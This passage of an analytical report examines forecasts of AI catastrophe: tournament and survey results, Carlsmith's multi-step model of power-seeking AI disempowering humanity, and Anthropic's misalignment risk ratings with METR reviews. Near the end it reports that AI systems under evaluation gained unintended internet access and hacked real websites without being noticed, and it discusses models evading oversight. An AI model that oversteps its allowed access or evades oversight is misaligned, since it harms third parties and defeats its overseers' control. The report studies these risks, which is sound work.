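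Researchers can avoid the bias by leaving out every forecast whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the forecast has already been settled. They can also ask for a separate probability for each year, so that they can check some of the answers early. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that sorting events by how soon they happened doesn't help, because the early group will be full of events that came sooner than a calibrated forecaster expected.

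Both kinds of selection make low estimates look worse than they were, and they would do the same to low estimates of AI disasters.

### Single experts and pooled forecasts

The more systematic records still point to overconfidence in individual forecasters. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) cites many studies in which people's probabilities and ranges were mostly too confident. So when one expert gives an event almost no chance, that probability is more likely to be too low than too high.

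Averages of many people's forecasts often err the other way. Suppose the true chance of an event is 2%, and nine experts say 0.1% while one says 50%. The nine understate the risk twentyfold, but the average of all ten forecasts is 5.1%, which is too high.

Cooke and colleagues report on a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, or 4.7%. The true number was 200, or 1.8%.

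Averages can also be too high when every forecaster has reasoned well. Suppose three experts all start from a 10% chance of an accident. Each then learns a different, independent fact that cuts the odds by two-thirds, and so estimates 3.6%. Their average is 3.6%, but someone who knew all three facts would estimate 0.4%. Moore and colleagues cite theory and evidence from the same project for correcting this by "extremizing", which means moving pooled forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

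The correction would be a mistake if the three experts had all learned the same fact, because 3.6% would then be right. In Cooke's panels, experts' errors were moderately correlated, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes. If most AI researchers have overlooked the same route to catastrophe, their average could be too low, and extremizing would lower it further. Too few forecasts on AI progress have resolved so far to show how much information and how many mistakes experts share.

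## Surveys and tournaments on AI catastrophe

Researchers have checked the forecasts of political experts and engineers against outcomes, but they can't do this with a probability of human extinction. They can instead put the same question to different people, or to the same people in different words. If the answers vary a lot, they are a poor guide to the size of the risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

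The most detailed answers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with one of the institute's research directors, Karger describes four stages:

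1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The institute merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and they revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

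Team members voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. For questions about distant dates, the institute also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

Extinction meant a population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar lists the final medians for AI.

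| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. They thought extinction by 2030 was 200 times as likely, although the two groups' estimates differed by only 0.02 percentage points.

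People also disagreed widely within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The often-quoted 3% is the median answer of 29 AI experts, all but two of whom gave answers between roughly one in 1,000 and near certainty.

Experts do not seem to give higher probabilities than superforecasters for every very unlikely event. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Karger points out that people can start from millions of years of data on asteroids; there is no such record for AI.

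### Four months of argument

Before participants saw one another's forecasts, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger is reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to the debate, because news about AI during those months could also have changed people's minds.

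People dropping out could have had the same effect. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose seven experts give 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 30%, with a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3% without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks those who left would mostly have kept their forecasts, and that the final medians represent the people who started.

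Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, as this explanation predicts. However, people who sincerely believe that the danger is decades away would do the same. The worried participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which is harder to explain by sincere belief alone.

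In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more focused debate between 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%, and the two groups barely moved towards each other. The researchers also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might settle the argument, but the best one they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

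The two groups were much closer about the next 1,000 years. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of AI disasters at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. This set included the loss of at least half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. At a constant yearly rate, a 30% chance over 1,000 years would be about 2.7% by 2100, or 27 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.1%. The broader definition explains some of that difference. Unless it explains nearly all of it, the sceptics must either expect most of the danger after 2100 or have given too low a figure for this century.

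Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive don't explain much of the disagreement in the original tournament. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that, by 2070, AI would be able to replace human labour completely or would transform the economy just as much. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

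### 2% or 1 in 30 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers changed far more with the wording of the question than the experts' did through months of debate. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The 5% seems repeatable, since *public opinion about existential risk*, a separate study of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years.

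In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

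The estimated chance of extinction from AI had fallen from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, that reduces the expected loss from 160 million lives to about 270. For comparison, the Shuttle managers' estimate, the worst of the engineering estimates described earlier, was too low by a factor of about 1,500.

Two things changed between the surveys, and either could have lowered the answers. One is the answer format. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, so people who want to say "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% without considering anything smaller. Karger's example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said she leaned towards optimism and then gave about 15%. With "1 in X", people have to decide how many zeros to write, and even 1 in 1,000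 can feel like a serious risk.

The other change is the list of events, which may have suggested that answers in the millions were normal. In later work, the institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several people then chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case their answers depended more on which events were listed than on their views about AI.

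To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups: percentages with and without the list, and "1 in X" with and without it. The institute's comparison covers only two of these combinations. The institute also asked the same people twice, and some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was too high.

A list of known probabilities doesn't always lower people's estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then raised his estimate to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The right answer was about one in 50,000.

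Death statistics show which guess about stings was more accurate. No such statistics exist for extinction caused by AI, so there is no way to tell whether the list made people's answers more or less accurate.

For extinction from any cause, the second answer, 1 in 15 million by 2100, was probably too low. At a constant rate, it means one extinction in more than a billion years. It is also about 1/650 of the superforecasters' estimate for natural causes alone. But this doesn't make 5% right, since the true chance could be far above 1 in 15 million and still far below 5%.

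The median for AI hardly changed as a share of the median for all causes, at 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second. Medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, so this may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that people had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers but very little idea of the absolute size of the risk from AI or from all causes.

These results all come from the public, and as of September 2024 the institute hadn't tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The format would probably affect them less, because many of them had settled views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a shift by a factor of 100, far smaller than the public's, would reduce the experts' 3% to 0.03%.

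### The questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table lists the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
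| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages exaggerate the error because they include only events that happened, as do the accident estimates that people look up after a disaster. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 40 AI milestones and four are reached, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they look far too low to anyone who checks only those four. The comparison between the two groups has the same flaw, since someone who gave 90% to every event would beat both.

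The four results also aren't independent surprises, because better language models improved all the scores. But other evidence suggests the forecasts were too low. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI experiment by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts expected $65 million. Karger, speaking before the end of that year, thought both figures would prove too low.

Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

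Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change works well on such questions until something goes wrong, so its success is little evidence that rare disasters won't happen.

The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the results don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth. The results do give the superforecasters a reason to raise their estimate, because they thought extinction was more likely if powerful AI came by 2070. Their answers imply that if they became certain it would come by then, their estimate would rise from about 0.2% to 1%.

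Those answers were already hard to reconcile. If extinction has a 1% chance given powerful AI by 2070, and a 0.225% chance overall, then the chance of powerful AI by 2070 can't be more than 22.5%. Yet the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060. This suggests that 0.2% may have been too low even by the superforecasters' own standards, though it doesn't prove a mistake, because the questions defined such AI differently and the medians may come from different people.

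### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament had only about 30 AI experts. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts asked researchers nearly the same questions in 2016 and 2022, and its *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024. The figures here are from October 2023.

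The survey asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is a broader event than extinction alone. Different respondents saw different versions of the question:

- When it asked about future AI advances causing this outcome, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- When it asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.
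- When it asked about AI advances causing it within the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so the median for the second version should have been no higher than the median for the first, but it was twice as high. Tversky and Koehler's work suggests a possible explanation, which is that naming a particular route to an event can make the event seem more likely. The respondents were AI researchers, so technical knowledge doesn't protect against this kind of error.

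Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. AI Impacts notes that researchers gave very different answers to two questions about human-level AI. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations being automated only by 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

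Quoting the mean estimate of 16.2% rather than the median of 5% makes AI seem about three times as dangerous. A few careless answers can raise a mean, as the section on models explained, but some researchers do think disaster is likely, and the median doesn't reflect how high their estimates are. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* instead reports the share of respondents who put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at roughly 10% or more, which was between 41.2% and 51.4% depending on the wording. When the survey asked how good or bad advanced AI would be overall, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example.

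### Epidemics caused with the help of AI

Extinction is unusually hard to forecast. The institute has also studied a less extreme danger, a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

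The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA would together cut the risk to 0.4%, which a summary on Longterm Wiki calls "almost back to baseline levels". Most of them didn't expect AI to reach the virologists' level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025 in tests with the institute's partners.

The historical record is too short to show whether 0.3% or 1.5% is the better figure. The chance of a century with no such epidemic is 74% at 0.3% a year and 22% at 1.5%. The fivefold increase may be more reliable than either figure, because the experts were comparing two situations that differed in only one respect. If the percentage format inflated both answers by the same factor, the ratio between them would still be right.

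Experts and superforecasters have also tended to agree more about AI's role in biological and cyber attacks than about extinction. As with asteroids, their estimates differ less when the question is about a particular mechanism or when there is a record of past events to start from.

### Who chose to answer

The table puts the main results side by side. The events differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

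| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% |
| Public, answering in percent | Same | 2% |
| Public, answering as "1 in X" after ten examples | Same | 0.000003% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 5% |
| 89 people at a Harvard event, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | 70% |

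The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Kestin and Soares surveyed people who had just attended a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The attendees were likely to be interested in the danger already, and they had just heard the case that AI is dangerous. The question also differs from the others because it assumes that nobody impedes AI development.

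Selection can be just as strong when it is harder to see, and using the median doesn't remove it. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers put a risk at 1% and the other 30 put it at 20%. The median is 1% if everyone answers a survey, but 20% if all the worried researchers answer and only a third of the others do.

The tournament's experts were not a random sample, because the institute recruited through advertisements, organisations and its own professional networks, and then chose from about 500 applicants. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This is a good reason to suspect that the experts' 3% is higher than a broader group of AI specialists would have given.

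It is less clear how much higher. Karger notes that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. The AI Impacts survey chose researchers because they had published papers, regardless of their views on AI risk, and their median was 5%. Their question covered a broader event with no deadline, and many invitees didn't take part, so the 5% can't confirm the 3%, but it does make the 3% hard to dismiss as the opinion of one movement.

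The superforecasters selected themselves too. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were serious. If others stayed away for the same reason, 0.38% is too high an estimate of what superforecasters in general believed.

The reason to trust superforecasters is their record on political and economic questions over a year or two. They often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, which works well when the future resembles the past. No technology has caused human extinction, so this method gives a low probability of extinction from AI almost regardless of what AI can do. The superforecasters' low probabilities for AI progress suggest that they gave too much weight to the past, at least on that subject. But experts who expect rapid change can overestimate it, as they did with carbon capture.

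The percentage format explains the tournament's numbers less well than the public's. The superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 and the AI experts gave 0.02%, so both groups could write very small percentages. The format could still have inflated their answers for 2100, for which many people have no clear figure in mind. A list of low example probabilities could just as easily have made those answers too small.

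The tournament's next group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If it happens, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

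## Risk models that multiply judged probabilities

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave one overall probability for each catastrophe. Another approach is to break a catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Engineers combine probabilities in a similar way for nuclear reactors, but they can test many of a reactor's parts. In a model of AI catastrophe, most or all of the numbers are judgements.

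### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070, and that this will drastically reduce how good the future can be. This event is broader than extinction because people could survive it. The last column of the table gives the running product of the probabilities.

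| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
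| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases to a few steps would double the total, such as raising the first to 70%, the third and fifth to 50% and the fourth to 80%.

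When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the six steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If all the steps were equally likely, 46% for each would give 1%, and 86% would give 40%. Neither 46% nor 86% looks like an extreme estimate for a single step. Carlsmith also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

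### How errors in the steps compound

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are slightly too close to 50%, with a recalibration slope of 1.3, about the average on Kalshi more than a month before an outcome. The forecaster says 34% for a step that is really 30% likely, and 84% for one that is 90% likely. The table shows the effect of multiplying six such steps. The last column applies the same slope to a single judgement of the whole chain.

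| True probability of each step | True total | Total from the stated steps | Total if judged directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.16% | 0.38% |
| 90% | 53% | 36% | 52% |

The same bias more than doubles the total in the first row and cuts the total in the second by about a third. Breaking the event into steps makes the first estimate more accurate, because people with this bias make smaller errors at 30% than at 0.07%. It makes the second estimate less accurate, because the direct judgement is close to 50%, where the bias has almost no effect.

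A forecaster who is too extreme makes the opposite errors. With a slope of 0.7, the stated steps would give 0.015% in the first case and 78% in the second.

Some of Carlsmith's six probabilities are above 50% and others are below, so these errors largely cancel. Correcting each one with a slope of 1.3 changes the overall probability only from 5.1% to 5.5%, and a slope of 0.7 changes it to 4.4%. Applying the same slopes directly to the 5.1% would give 2.2% and 11%. The effect of a correction borrowed from prediction markets therefore depends on whether it is applied to the individual steps or to the overall probability.

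Errors from consistent pessimism or optimism don't cancel in this way. The total would be 11% if the true odds of every step were 1.5 times Carlsmith's estimates, and 2% if his estimates were all 1.5 times too high.

### Linked steps and missing routes

One objection to long chains is that they make disasters look too unlikely. Carlsmith discusses several reasons this might happen and cites Yudkowsky's term for the problem, the "multiple stage fallacy".

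When people judge the probability of a later step, they may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of two steps towards catastrophe has a 70% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 40% chance, and multiplying gives 16%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 62.5%, and the correct total is 40% × 62.5%, or 25%.

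People may also be reluctant to write very high probabilities. If someone splits a 90% step into three equally likely parts, each part should get about 97%. If they write 90% for each part instead, the step's probability falls to 73%.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second step. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, which holds only if the six probabilities are right. The product also excludes catastrophes without power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. Adding more routes would make the estimate more complete but could inflate it, since people tend to assign a higher probability to an outcome when it is described in more detail.

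Carlsmith replies that a short chain, or a single overall guess, can hide the fact that many things have to happen. Writing out the steps also shows people where they disagree. A reader who is certain that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. Another reader might also use 100% but put the fifth step at 10%, which gives 2.0%. If they compared only their totals, they wouldn't know that they disagree about whether people could contain a trillion-dollar disaster.

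Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. That is close to his six-step estimate, but it is a weak check because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

He thought the figure might be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and because he discusses AI risk mainly with people who worry about it.

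Different people can also put very different numbers into the same chain. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of existential hazards. Two of them concerned the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and biosecurity then fails, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Writing out a chain doesn't reduce such a disagreement, though it may make it easier to understand.

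### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to a less extreme danger, for which there are records of past cases. They built nine models of cyberattacks, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model estimates the expected economic damage per year as a product of four factors:

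expected damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself a chain, because an attacker has to get through several stages, such as gaining access to a network and running malicious code. The researchers built each model in three stages:

1. They estimated every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past attacks, data on current threats and expert review.
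2. They asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine models, discussed their disagreements and answered again. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts, and a human expert checked those answers for implausible values.
3. A computer repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, which produced a range of possible totals.

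In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. Expected damage was significantly higher still for an AI system that could reliably do every task in the two tests. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. Because the four factors are multiplied, modest rises in all of them can increase the damage greatly. A 50% rise in each multiplies it by about five.

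Errors in the judged probabilities also multiply. If each of four probabilities could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81 if all the errors ran the same way. Independent errors would partly cancel, so the comparable range would be about a factor of nine in either direction.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more about AI systems that could do harder tasks. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but often expected smaller increases in the quantities, which lowered their estimates of total risk. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. Without outcomes to compare the estimates with, we can't tell which group was closer to the truth.

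Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. Their estimates of how much AI increases the damage may be more reliable than their estimates of the damage itself. The increase is the damage with AI divided by the damage without it, so an error that changes both by the same factor cancels out, as in the forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a shorter chain for organisations deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure gets past the safeguards and causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. Each factor needs its own evidence; ordinary test runs can help estimate the first, but the second requires tests of what the safeguards do after something has gone wrong. Srivastava has tried the method only on a hypothetical customer-refund system, and warns that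 the result leaves out misuse and any pathway nobody has thought of.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

A calculated risk also leaves out the chance that the calculation is unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks this chance can matter more than the calculated figure. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) · P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) · P(flawed)

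Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the analysis is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

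A 1% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. Experts also make mistakes that checking the arithmetic would not reveal. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

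The risk if the analysis is flawed, one in a thousand in the example, is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed risk if the analysis is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

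If the assumed risk is below about one in 10,000, the possible flaw hardly matters. Above that, the total rises almost in proportion to the assumed risk, and the original analysis contributes very little. The argument can therefore show that a tiny figure is unreliable, but finding a better one requires a reasonable estimate of the risk without the analysis.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, began work, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues point out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is far larger than the calculated risk.

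The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the accelerator had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be left to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. When they corrected the flaw using other evidence, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit, so the error in the analysis did not mean that the danger was greater.

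Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in an analysis could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower than calculated. But when the calculated risk is extremely small, they argue, almost any other value would be larger. For the same reason, doubt about an analysis should lower the estimate when the calculated risk is close to 100%.

Another objection is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel.

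The best suggested remedy is to have several independent arguments for safety. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. Arguments that share a theory or a dataset offer much less protection. Some claimed probabilities are too small for any such set of arguments to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole.

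For many AI estimates, correcting for the chance that the model is wrong makes only a small difference. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. Carlsmith's chain, for example, gives a risk of 5.1%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chain is badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 1%, the total falls to 4.3%, and if it is 20%, the total rises to 8.1%.

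The argument is much stronger against the superforecasters' median of 0.0001% for extinction caused by AI by 2030, which is one in a million, as in the example above. But a forecaster who gives an overall judgement may already have allowed for being wrong, in which case adding the correction would count the same doubt twice.

### Risk levels in words

According to Murray and colleagues, AI companies usually require extra safeguards once a model's abilities pass a set limit, and don't measure the risk itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk assessments, but it gives its conclusions in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk that misaligned actions by its models, meaning actions at odds with what people intend, would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible".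 By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Readers can't tell from these words whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

The August assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has much the same structure as the numerical models. According to a blog post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report divides misalignment into three kinds and treats the risk from each as a product of three terms. The table gives the levels that the post lists.

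| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, affecting a wide range of situations | Very low | No level given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, affecting only particular situations | Low, for chance and harm together | Low, for chance and harm together | Low |

Ratings such as "low" must be given numerical values before they can be multiplied. Two "low" probabilities multiply to 1% if "low" means 10%, but to one in a million if it means 0.1%. A "low" harm needs a separate scale because harm isn't a probability. Srivastava's method avoids the problem by never multiplying such ratings.

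The terms also depend on one another, because several of them assume that the models have little ability to evade oversight in secret. Suppose that two of these terms are each 1% if the assumption is true, so that their product is 0.01%. If there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false, and both terms would then be 30%, the combined probability is about 0.46%, or 46 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show how a single doubt can undermine several reassuring judgements at once.

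Anthropic allowed for some of this doubt by rating the risk "low", although its individual claims implied "very low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees with that adjustment but criticises the assumption that the eight listed pathways cover the danger well enough. thezvi also doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour. During its evaluations, AI systems had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company did not notice until a later review.

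METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these ratings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the models' training. They found the company's report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

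How long a risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. A risk that is low because safeguards work may stay low as models improve, but one that is low because the models aren't yet capable enough will rise with their abilities unless something else changes. Separate estimates of ability, intent and safeguards would show this difference, which a single rating of "low" hides.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development as very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company hadn't adequately supported this rating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk was low for the models covered by the August assessment, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's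 own early warning threshold.

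## Tests of the probabilities that language models state

Murray and colleagues took some of the probabilities in their cyberattack models from language models acting as experts. Anyone can likewise ask a language model for the probability of AI catastrophe, and can word the question a hundred different ways in a few minutes. Language models have forecast thousands of events with known outcomes, so researchers can check the models' small probabilities, at least down to a few per cent.

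### Three meanings of "confidence"

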